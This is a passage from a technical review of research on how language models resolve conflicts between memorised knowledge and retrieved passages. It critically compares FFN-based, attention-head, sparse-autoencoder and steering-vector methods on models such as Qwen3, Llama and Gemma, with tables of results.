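The "wrong" passages are often just unhelpful. Li and colleagues make them by retrieving a passage on a similar subject that doesn't contain the remembered answer. One question asks which Old Trafford club Joe Ford played for, and the passage is about another footballer, Peter Ford. It gives no reason to doubt the remembered answer, "Manchester United", so the two don't really conflict. Another question asks who was elected president of Mexico in 2000. The remembered answer is "Vicente Fox", and the passage describes Fox's difficulties in carrying out his reforms. It doesn't contain his full name, but if anything it supports the answer.

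### The neuron tests

Li and colleagues also search the trained models for neurons that respond differently to the two kinds of input. They record the activation of every FFN neuron at the last position of the prompt, which avoids the doubt about token positions in ParamMute's pilot study.

For Qwen3-1.7B, they compare 9,288 inputs where memory is right and the passage wrong with 9,959 where the reverse is true. A Welch t-test checks whether a neuron's average activation differs between the groups, without assuming that it varies equally in both. With 6,144 neurons in a layer, hundreds would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 5% by 6,144, so a neuron counts as sensitive only if its p-value is below about 0.000008. The table gives the average percentage of sensitive neurons in each part of the network:

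| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8 | 25.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 5.2 | 57.6 |

The pattern existed before SPARK training. In layer 20 (counting from zero) of the smaller model, 73.5% of neurons are sensitive in the original version and 66.3% in the SPARK version.

These neurons aren't necessarily involved in unfaithful answers, because the test compares two sets of inputs regardless of how the model answered. An input with a correct passage is in the same group whether Qwen follows the passage or ignores it. Like ParamMute's pilot study, the test doesn't compare those two outcomes.

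The inputs also differ in ways other than whether memory is right. The correct passages come from the datasets and contain the answer. The wrong passages come from a separate retrieval system and were chosen because they lack the remembered answer. A neuron could therefore pass the test by responding to the presence of an answer in the passage or to the style of one document collection. The mix of datasets differs too, as it did in ParamMute's pilot study. For Qwen3-8B, SearchQA supplies 47% of the inputs where memory is right and 17% of those where it is wrong.

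With groups this large, a gap of only about 0.064 standard deviations is enough in Qwen3-1.7B, even after the correction. Since the inputs differ in all these ways, it isn't surprising that most neurons in the late layers have a gap that large. A group that includes six in every ten neurons is also little help in finding where in a layer the conflict is handled.

Some of the reported effect sizes either are wrong or come from different data than the significance tests. In layer 0 of Qwen3-1.7B, the 100 neurons with the largest effects differ between the groups by 1.53 standard deviations on average, more than in the late layers, yet 0.0% of the layer's neurons differ significantly. With over 9,000 inputs in each group, a difference that large would easily be significant. Large but insignificant effects are typical of very small samples, so the effect sizes may come from a small subset of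 the inputs.

### Depth as an explanation

The increase from early to late layers may result from measuring at the last position. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, so the residual stream there starts out the same for every input. Differences between prompts can reach that position only through attention, and they accumulate over many layers. Almost any difference between two groups of prompts should therefore affect few neurons in the first layers and many in the later ones. Running the same t-tests on the same prompts, grouped by length or dataset instead, would show whether the pattern has anything to do with knowledge conflicts.

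Depth could also explain SPARK's main evidence linking the neurons to the multipliers. For each layer, Li and colleagues compare the share of sensitive neurons with how far the multiplier moves from 1. The correlation is 0.677 across the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and 0.768 across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. They conclude that training adjusts a layer according to its relevance to knowledge conflicts.

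But two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. The paper lists the share of sensitive neurons for 10 layers of the smaller model and 12 of the larger one. In both models, the correlation between this share and the layer number is about 0.85. If the change in the multiplier had the same correlation with depth, depth alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, between the share and the change, which is right between the reported values.

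One reason to expect larger changes in later layers is that the multiplier depends on $w \cdot h$, and SPARK doesn't normalise $h$ first. The norm of the residual stream usually grows as the layers add to it, so weights of the same size will move a late multiplier further than an early one. Recomputing the correlation after removing the trend with depth would take little work, since the data already exist.

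Li and colleagues provide better evidence by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of input apart using only Qwen3-8B's multipliers. It reached an AUC of 0.707 on 1,200 inputs. The controller has evidently learned to treat the two groups somewhat differently, though it could be responding to whether the passage contains an answer.

### SPARK against other methods

The main comparison uses the standard versions of the six datasets that ParamMute also draws on. It measures F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. These are the averages:

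| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 56.02 | 75.08 |
| IRCAN | 45.09 | 74.14 |
| CK-PLUG (adjusts output probabilities) | 63.12 | 69.47 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.36 | 73.69 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 62.13 | 75.37 |
| SPARK | 66.96 | 75.94 |

(The paper gives fine-tuning an average of 75.23 on the larger model, but its six scores average 73.69.)

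CoRect scores only 61.01 on Qwen3-8B here, 14 points below the untouched model. On Qwen3-1.7B, it is also below the untouched model according to the paper's text, but above it according to the table. The result for the larger model is hard to reconcile with CoRect's own tests, where it improved every model. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks for the answer inside special tags and warns that the passage may be wrong. A method that keeps pushing the model towards words from the passage could easily interfere with both. Running CoRect in this comparison with its original prompt would show how much of the drop comes from the method itself.

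SPARK gains 10.9 points on the smaller model but only 0.9 on the larger one. Much of the gain on the smaller model comes from learning to give an answer at all. In the paper's examples, the original model sometimes replies "Unknown" or leaves the answer blank. Li and colleagues trained a version with only the format reward, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. On SearchQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it averaged 64.14, compared with 57.16 for the original model and 67.86 for full SPARK. The format reward alone therefore produces about two thirds of the improvement on the smaller model, but none in Qwen3-8B.

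Separate scores for Qwen3-8B show where its smaller gain comes from. The averages over the six datasets are:

| Inputs | Untouched | SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage both right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

The last row is the situation that ParamMute addresses, and SPARK makes no difference there. SPARK helps a lot in the middle row, where the model has to disregard the passage and answer from memory. For Qwen3-8B, then, SPARK is good evidence that adjusting FFNs can help a model use its memory when the passage is unhelpful, but it provides no evidence on these inputs that FFNs cause the model to ignore accurate passages.

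SPARK raised the share of answers that matched ConFiQA's counterfactual passages from 27.2% to 28.6% on simple questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions. This rise is unexpected because SPARK's training rewards correct answers over ones that match false passages. It could come from better formatting, better reading of long passages, or a real increase in reliance on the context.

SPARK also does little damage to general knowledge. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.79 to 74.66, and the smaller model's from 60.24 to 59.04. But MMLU is multiple-choice, and ParamMute's damage hardly showed on a multiple-choice test either. A test with long calculations would be a better check.

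### Fixed or adjustable?

Li and colleagues also tested multipliers that stay the same for every input. This is their most direct evidence against fixed layers. The averages for SPARK match its scores on HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA, so the first row below is the untouched model's average on those three:

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 59.94 | 78.31 |
| Fixed multipliers | 60.16 | 78.34 |
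| Input-dependent multipliers (SPARK) | 69.11 | 79.21 |

On SPARK's task, fixed multipliers barely improve on the untouched model, so nearly all of SPARK's gain depends on adjusting the FFNs to the input. This is weaker evidence about ParamMute, because half of SPARK's training examples call for more reliance on memory and half for less. If the fixed multipliers were trained on the same mixture, no single setting could suit both halves, and staying near 1 would be a reasonable compromise. ParamMute only needs the model to follow the passage, so a fixed setting could work much better there.

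The baselines don't include ParamMute, although the two research groups overlap and its code is public. The published scores can't be compared directly because the two papers use different models and measures. The most useful comparison would train both methods on one model, using only examples with accurate passages, then test them on questions where the model's memory is wrong. If adjusting the multipliers still worked better than silencing eight FFNs, different questions would probably need different layers.

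## Rival locations: attention heads and directions in the residual stream

ParamMute, CoRect and SPARK all change FFNs to influence how a model uses its context. Other researchers have controlled this without changing FFNs, by removing attention heads or adding a vector to the residual stream. If a model's use of context depends on those parts of the network, the late FFNs may only carry out what earlier layers have already determined.

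### Memory heads and context heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", using only countries whose capital the model could already name.

In the first experiment, the output of FFN or attention blocks was set to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, removing early FFNs strongly affected the probability of the model's answer, while removing late ones had little or no effect. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the middle and late attention blocks mattered most.

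They then cut the attention links from the last position to individual parts of the prompt. When the model was answering from memory, cutting the link to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and cutting the link to "France" in the first sentence made it less likely. So attention seems to collect the memorised answer from the position of "France", much as it collects the context's answer from the position of "Rome". This differs from the simple picture in which attention brings the context's answer and a late FFN supplies the remembered one. FFNs could still be where the memory is stored, because early FFNs may have added information about Paris at the position of "France" before any head collected it.

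To score a single head, the group ran the prompt once as it was and once with "Rome" replaced by an unknown token. They then reran the original prompt with that head's output taken from the damaged run and every other head held fixed. The head's context score is the drop in the lead of "Rome" over "Paris":

$$S = [P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})]_{\text{original}} - [P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})]_{\text{patched}}$$

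If "Rome" leads by 60% to 30% originally and by 45% to 40% after the swap, the score is 0.25. A similar test that hides the country's name gives a memory score. Jin and colleagues call heads that support the context's answer *context heads* and heads that support the memorized answer *memory heads*. But the procedure holds only the other heads fixed, so the outputs of later FFNs can still change in response to the swap. A head that causes a later FFN to promote "Paris" would therefore count as a memory head.

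Their method, PH3, removes the heads that most harm the desired answer, usually about 5% of all heads. The table gives the percentage of answers from each source on the capitals test:

| Model | Memory, unmodified | Memory, after pruning for it | Context, unmodified | Context, after pruning for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
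| Llama 2 7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

These very large effects aren't limited to capitals. Heads chosen on the capitals test also raised Llama 2 7B's use of memory from 18.8% to 73.7% on questions about official languages.

The effect is much smaller with real retrieved passages. On 1,000 Natural Questions items with five passages each, pruning raised recall of the correct answer by an average of 4.8 points across three models. (The paper's reported gain of 6.2 points matches pruning combined with an instruction to use the context. The instruction alone gives 2.4.) Many of these passages probably don't conflict with the model's memory, which would leave less for pruning to correct. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

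One of their side experiments suggests that not every answer matching the model's memory should be counted as memorised. When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it now seemed to copy that answer from the prompt.

### Heads that change sides

The terms "memory head" and "context head" imply that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this in a 26-layer Gemma model by comparing two kinds of conflict. The first is a single false sentence, as Jin and colleagues used, and the second is a coherent paragraph that supports the false answer with invented evidence.

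The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer with a single false sentence. The changes are in percentage points:

| Head (layer, number) | Sentence: context's answer | Sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: context's answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
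| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

All four heads look like memory heads in the sentence test, since removing them helps the context's answer. (One version of the paper calls them context heads, which doesn't fit the numbers.) In the paragraph test, removing heads 9,3 and 13,5 has the opposite effect. Removing these two to make the model more faithful would make it less faithful on longer, more persuasive passages, which are closer to what a search system returns.

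Whole FFNs were no more consistent. Only one of the 26 raised the probability of the memorised answer on all three kinds of prompt (no passage, false sentence and false paragraph) when removed, compared with six attention blocks. Part of this inconsistency may come from general damage to the model. The model names the right capital 94% of the time without a passage, so damage can hardly raise that figure, and about 1% of the time with a false paragraph, so damage can hardly lower it. The reversals in single heads are harder to explain this way, because the other two heads kept their roles on the same prompts.

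Another problem is that removing more heads can have a smaller effect. With false paragraphs, the memorised answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%. A head's output depends on what earlier heads have written to the residual stream, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

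Li, Chen and Tong show how this can happen in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. In this simplified version, head A marks the answer in the passage and head B uses the mark to copy "Taiwan". Without the mark, head B recalls "Germany" instead. Suppose we want the memorised answer:

| Intervention | Head B adds to Taiwan, Germany | Final scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | Taiwan |
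| Remove A | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | Germany |
| Remove A and B | nothing | 0, 0 | Neither |
| Subtract both heads' saved outputs | 0, 3 | −4, 2 | Germany |

Each head seems to support the context in the unmodified model, so simple pruning removes both and loses the memorised answer. The last row shows their method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). It runs the model once to save the chosen heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them (with a negative scale here) during a second run. The correction for head B is (−4, −1), based on B's output in the first run, so it doesn't remove B's new support for "Germany".

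JuICE also chooses heads more carefully. It scores them on just four examples, which cover the different kinds of conflict, and keeps only those that never hurt the desired answer in any of them. In tests of steering models towards memory despite a false paragraph, JuICE raised average accuracy over six sets of facts from 0.2% to 73.4% in Gemma and from 0.2% to 83.0% in Llama 2 7B. PH3 reached 42.4% and 54.5%. A version of JuICE with a single run reached 52.7% and 71.1%, so both the choice of heads and the second run seem to help.

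Steering towards the context matters more for unfaithful answers, and there the advantage is smaller. These are the percentages of answers that match the passage on NQ-Swap, with context-aware decoding (CAD) for comparison:

| Model | Unmodified | CAD | PH3 | Single run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 38.7 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 29.7 | 49.5 |
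| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 35.3 |

JuICE is only 0.6 to 1.5 points ahead of the best alternative in each model. Its average lead across five datasets is larger, partly because of a task that involves completing proverbs with unusual endings, where it scored 75.4% in Llama 3 8B and PH3 scored 48.5%. The results are good evidence that attention heads can control the choice of source, but on question answering a method that adjusts only the output probabilities does nearly as well in two of the three models.

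### Sparse features in the middle layers

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on residual stream activations at the last position of the prompt to tell whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the classifiers' accuracy rose from the first layer to the middle layers and then declined.

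The classifiers gave similar results on the residual stream, FFN activations and attention outputs, so these results don't indicate whether the signal comes from the FFNs or from attention. The classifiers detect a conflict but don't show how the model resolves it. Some of their success may come from awkward text in the substituted passages.

To influence the choice, Zhao and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a residual-stream vector $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary:

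$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i, \qquad z_i \ge 0$$

Each $f_i$ is the direction of one *feature*, $z_i$ is how active it is, and most $z_i$ are zero. Researchers hope that a feature will correspond to one recognisable property more often than a neuron does.

The SpARE method takes prompts in which the context conflicts with what the model has memorized and divides them by whether the model answered from the context or from memory. ParamMute's pilot study lacks this comparison. SpARE then selects the features whose activity is most informative about which answer the model gave.

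When steering towards the context, it removes memory features and adds context features, up to their usual levels. Suppose a memory feature has an activation of 3 and averages 2 when the model answers from memory. SpARE removes 2. If a context feature has an activation of 1 and averages 4 when the model follows the context, SpARE adds 3. With a strength setting $\alpha$, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \alpha(-2f_{\text{memory}} + 3f_{\text{context}})$$

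On NQ-Swap, steering Llama 3 8B toward the context with SpARE raised the share of answers that matched the context from 42.7% to 77.7%. Steering it toward memory raised the share that matched memory from 26.6% to 47.5%. Showing the model worked examples of the desired behaviour gave 73.4% for context and 43.7% for memory, so SpARE's advantage over a well-designed prompt is fairly small.

Editing worked best in the middle of the network. The main tests on Llama 3 8B used layers 13 to 16, which come before ParamMute's range of roughly layers 19 to 27. But the tests on Gemma 2 9B used layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 out of 42, which overlap with ParamMute's range when both are measured as a proportion of network depth.

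When Zhao and colleagues also removed features without adding any, the model gave neither the context's answer nor the memorised one. If the two answers simply competed, removing support for one should have produced the other. Evidently, either the removed features do more than promote one source's answer, or removing them leaves the model unable to answer at all.

SpARE may also edit many features that don't help. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) strengthened SpARE's candidate features one at a time, and some single features worked better than the whole set. Their method, KPI, strengthens a feature and records which others become more active. It keeps the features that many others activate, in the layer where steering works best and in earlier layers.

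In Gemma 2 9B, this left eight features. On questions that the models had originally answered from memory, these are the percentages that steering changed to the context's answer:

| Model | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, KPI | Macnoise, SpARE | Macnoise, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

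The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18%, from 56.7% to 66.8%. More than half of this gain comes from Gemma on Macnoise, another set of questions with false passages. Zhang and colleagues say that SpARE chose its layers badly in that test. KPI did less damage than SpARE on questions without a conflict, keeping at least 95% of answers correct in every test, while SpARE fell as low as 76.8%.

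*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that picking the top-ranked features works poorly on several text-generation tasks. To address this, it *adds* lower-ranked features that resemble the chosen ones. A feature's rank is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that feature.

### One direction for both sources

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found that a single number in one layer may be enough to control whether a model follows the context or ignores it. They trained models on prompts that pair a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction either to ignore the context or to follow only the context. The passage and question are the same under both instructions, so topic and fame can't explain a difference between the two runs.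 The trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Gemma 2 were 85–95% accurate on the task.

The group copied attention outputs at the last position from one run to the other to find the important layers. They then looked for one direction $u$ in the residual stream of a single layer that could switch the answer. If $u$ has length 1, the stream's position along it is $u \cdot h$, and setting this to a chosen value $c$ gives

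$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

The same direction worked in base models and in instruction-tuned models without the special training, even when the prompt didn't specify which source to use. So it seems to control something the models already had. Models that did better at the task also separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along the direction. But the search for layers patched only attention outputs, so it couldn't have identified an FFN as the source of the signal.

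Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, derived a direction without training the model. They averaged the residual stream over a set of questions, first alone and then with a false passage added, and subtracted one average from the other. On NQ-Swap with Llama 3.1 8B, adding the resulting vector raised memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and subtracting it raised contextual answers from 49.4% to 55.5%.

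Because only one side of this comparison has a passage, the direction could just reflect whether a passage is present. Lou and colleagues checked by deriving another direction from irrelevant passages:

| Test set | Memory: unsteered | Conflict direction | Irrelevant-passage direction | Context: unsteered | Conflict direction | Irrelevant-passage direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 96.5 | 83.2 |
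| MacNoise | 46.2 | 73.5 | 62.1 | 27.4 | 44.5 | 34.0 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 29.7 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The conflict direction works better than the irrelevant-passage direction in every test, so it represents more than whether a passage is present. But the irrelevant-passage direction achieves between about half and four fifths of the same gain when steering towards memory, so a large part of that gain may come from making the model behave as if it had no passage. The conflict itself matters more when steering towards the context, except on MemoTrap.

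The direction also transferred to other tasks, but unevenly. A direction derived from simple factual conflicts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, whose documents are deliberately false. On CRAG, whose retrieved passages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, it raised the score only from 23.7% to 25.8%, and it barely affected conflicts in CounterFact. These results support Lou and colleagues' description of the direction as a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism.

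### Where an unfaithful answer begins

Attention may fail to bring "Taiwan" forward, an FFN may add too much support for "Germany", or a signal in the middle layers may affect both. The last possibility would account for several findings. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened their main feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, most heads in a later layer attended more to the correct answer in the passage, so a change to the residual stream can work through attention. The FFNs also receive the altered stream and might add less support for "Germany" as a result. In Llama 3 8B, where SpARE intervenes in earlier layers than ParamMute, high FFN activity could therefore result from a signal in those earlier layers. Measuring ParamMute's activation gap again after steering with SpARE would test this.

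Removing five neighbouring late FFNs hardly affected GPT-2 XL's answers, which is harder to reconcile with the finding that switching off eight FFNs in Llama 3 8B noticeably reduced memorised answers. The models differ, and the GPT-2 XL test removed only about a tenth of the model's FFNs, compared with a quarter in Llama 3 8B, so other late FFNs in GPT-2 XL may have made up for the missing ones. ParamMute's comparison with attention suppression is too uneven to show whether FFNs or attention matter more. Repeating Jin and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, with retrieved passages and the same layers ParamMute used, would be much more informative.

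The reversals that Li, Chen and Tong found conflict with any account that gives an attention head or an FFN a permanent role. They fit better with SPARK's finding that adjustments need to depend on the input.

As with IRCAN and CoRect, successful steering does not show where the failure began. Zhang and colleagues found that the vector for their layer-28 feature worked about as well when they added it in earlier layers. If a successful correction revealed the source of the error, the same error would have to begin in several layers. Lou and colleagues provide an even clearer example, because they derived their direction without any unfaithful answers. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage and answered from the passage when it had one. The direction therefore contains no direct information about what goes wrong in an unfaithful answer, but subtracting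 it still makes such answers less common.

To look for the origin, one could find two wordings of a question that, with the same passage, lead the same model to answer "Taiwan" (faithful) and "Germany" (unfaithful). Copying the residual stream at the last position from the faithful run into the unfaithful one, one layer at a time, would show how early the copied state is enough to restore "Taiwan". Repeating this with the later FFN outputs held at their unfaithful values would show whether the correction needs those FFNs. A negative result would still need careful interpretation, because Zhang and colleagues point out that models can have backup circuits with similar functions, so blocking one route may just activate another.
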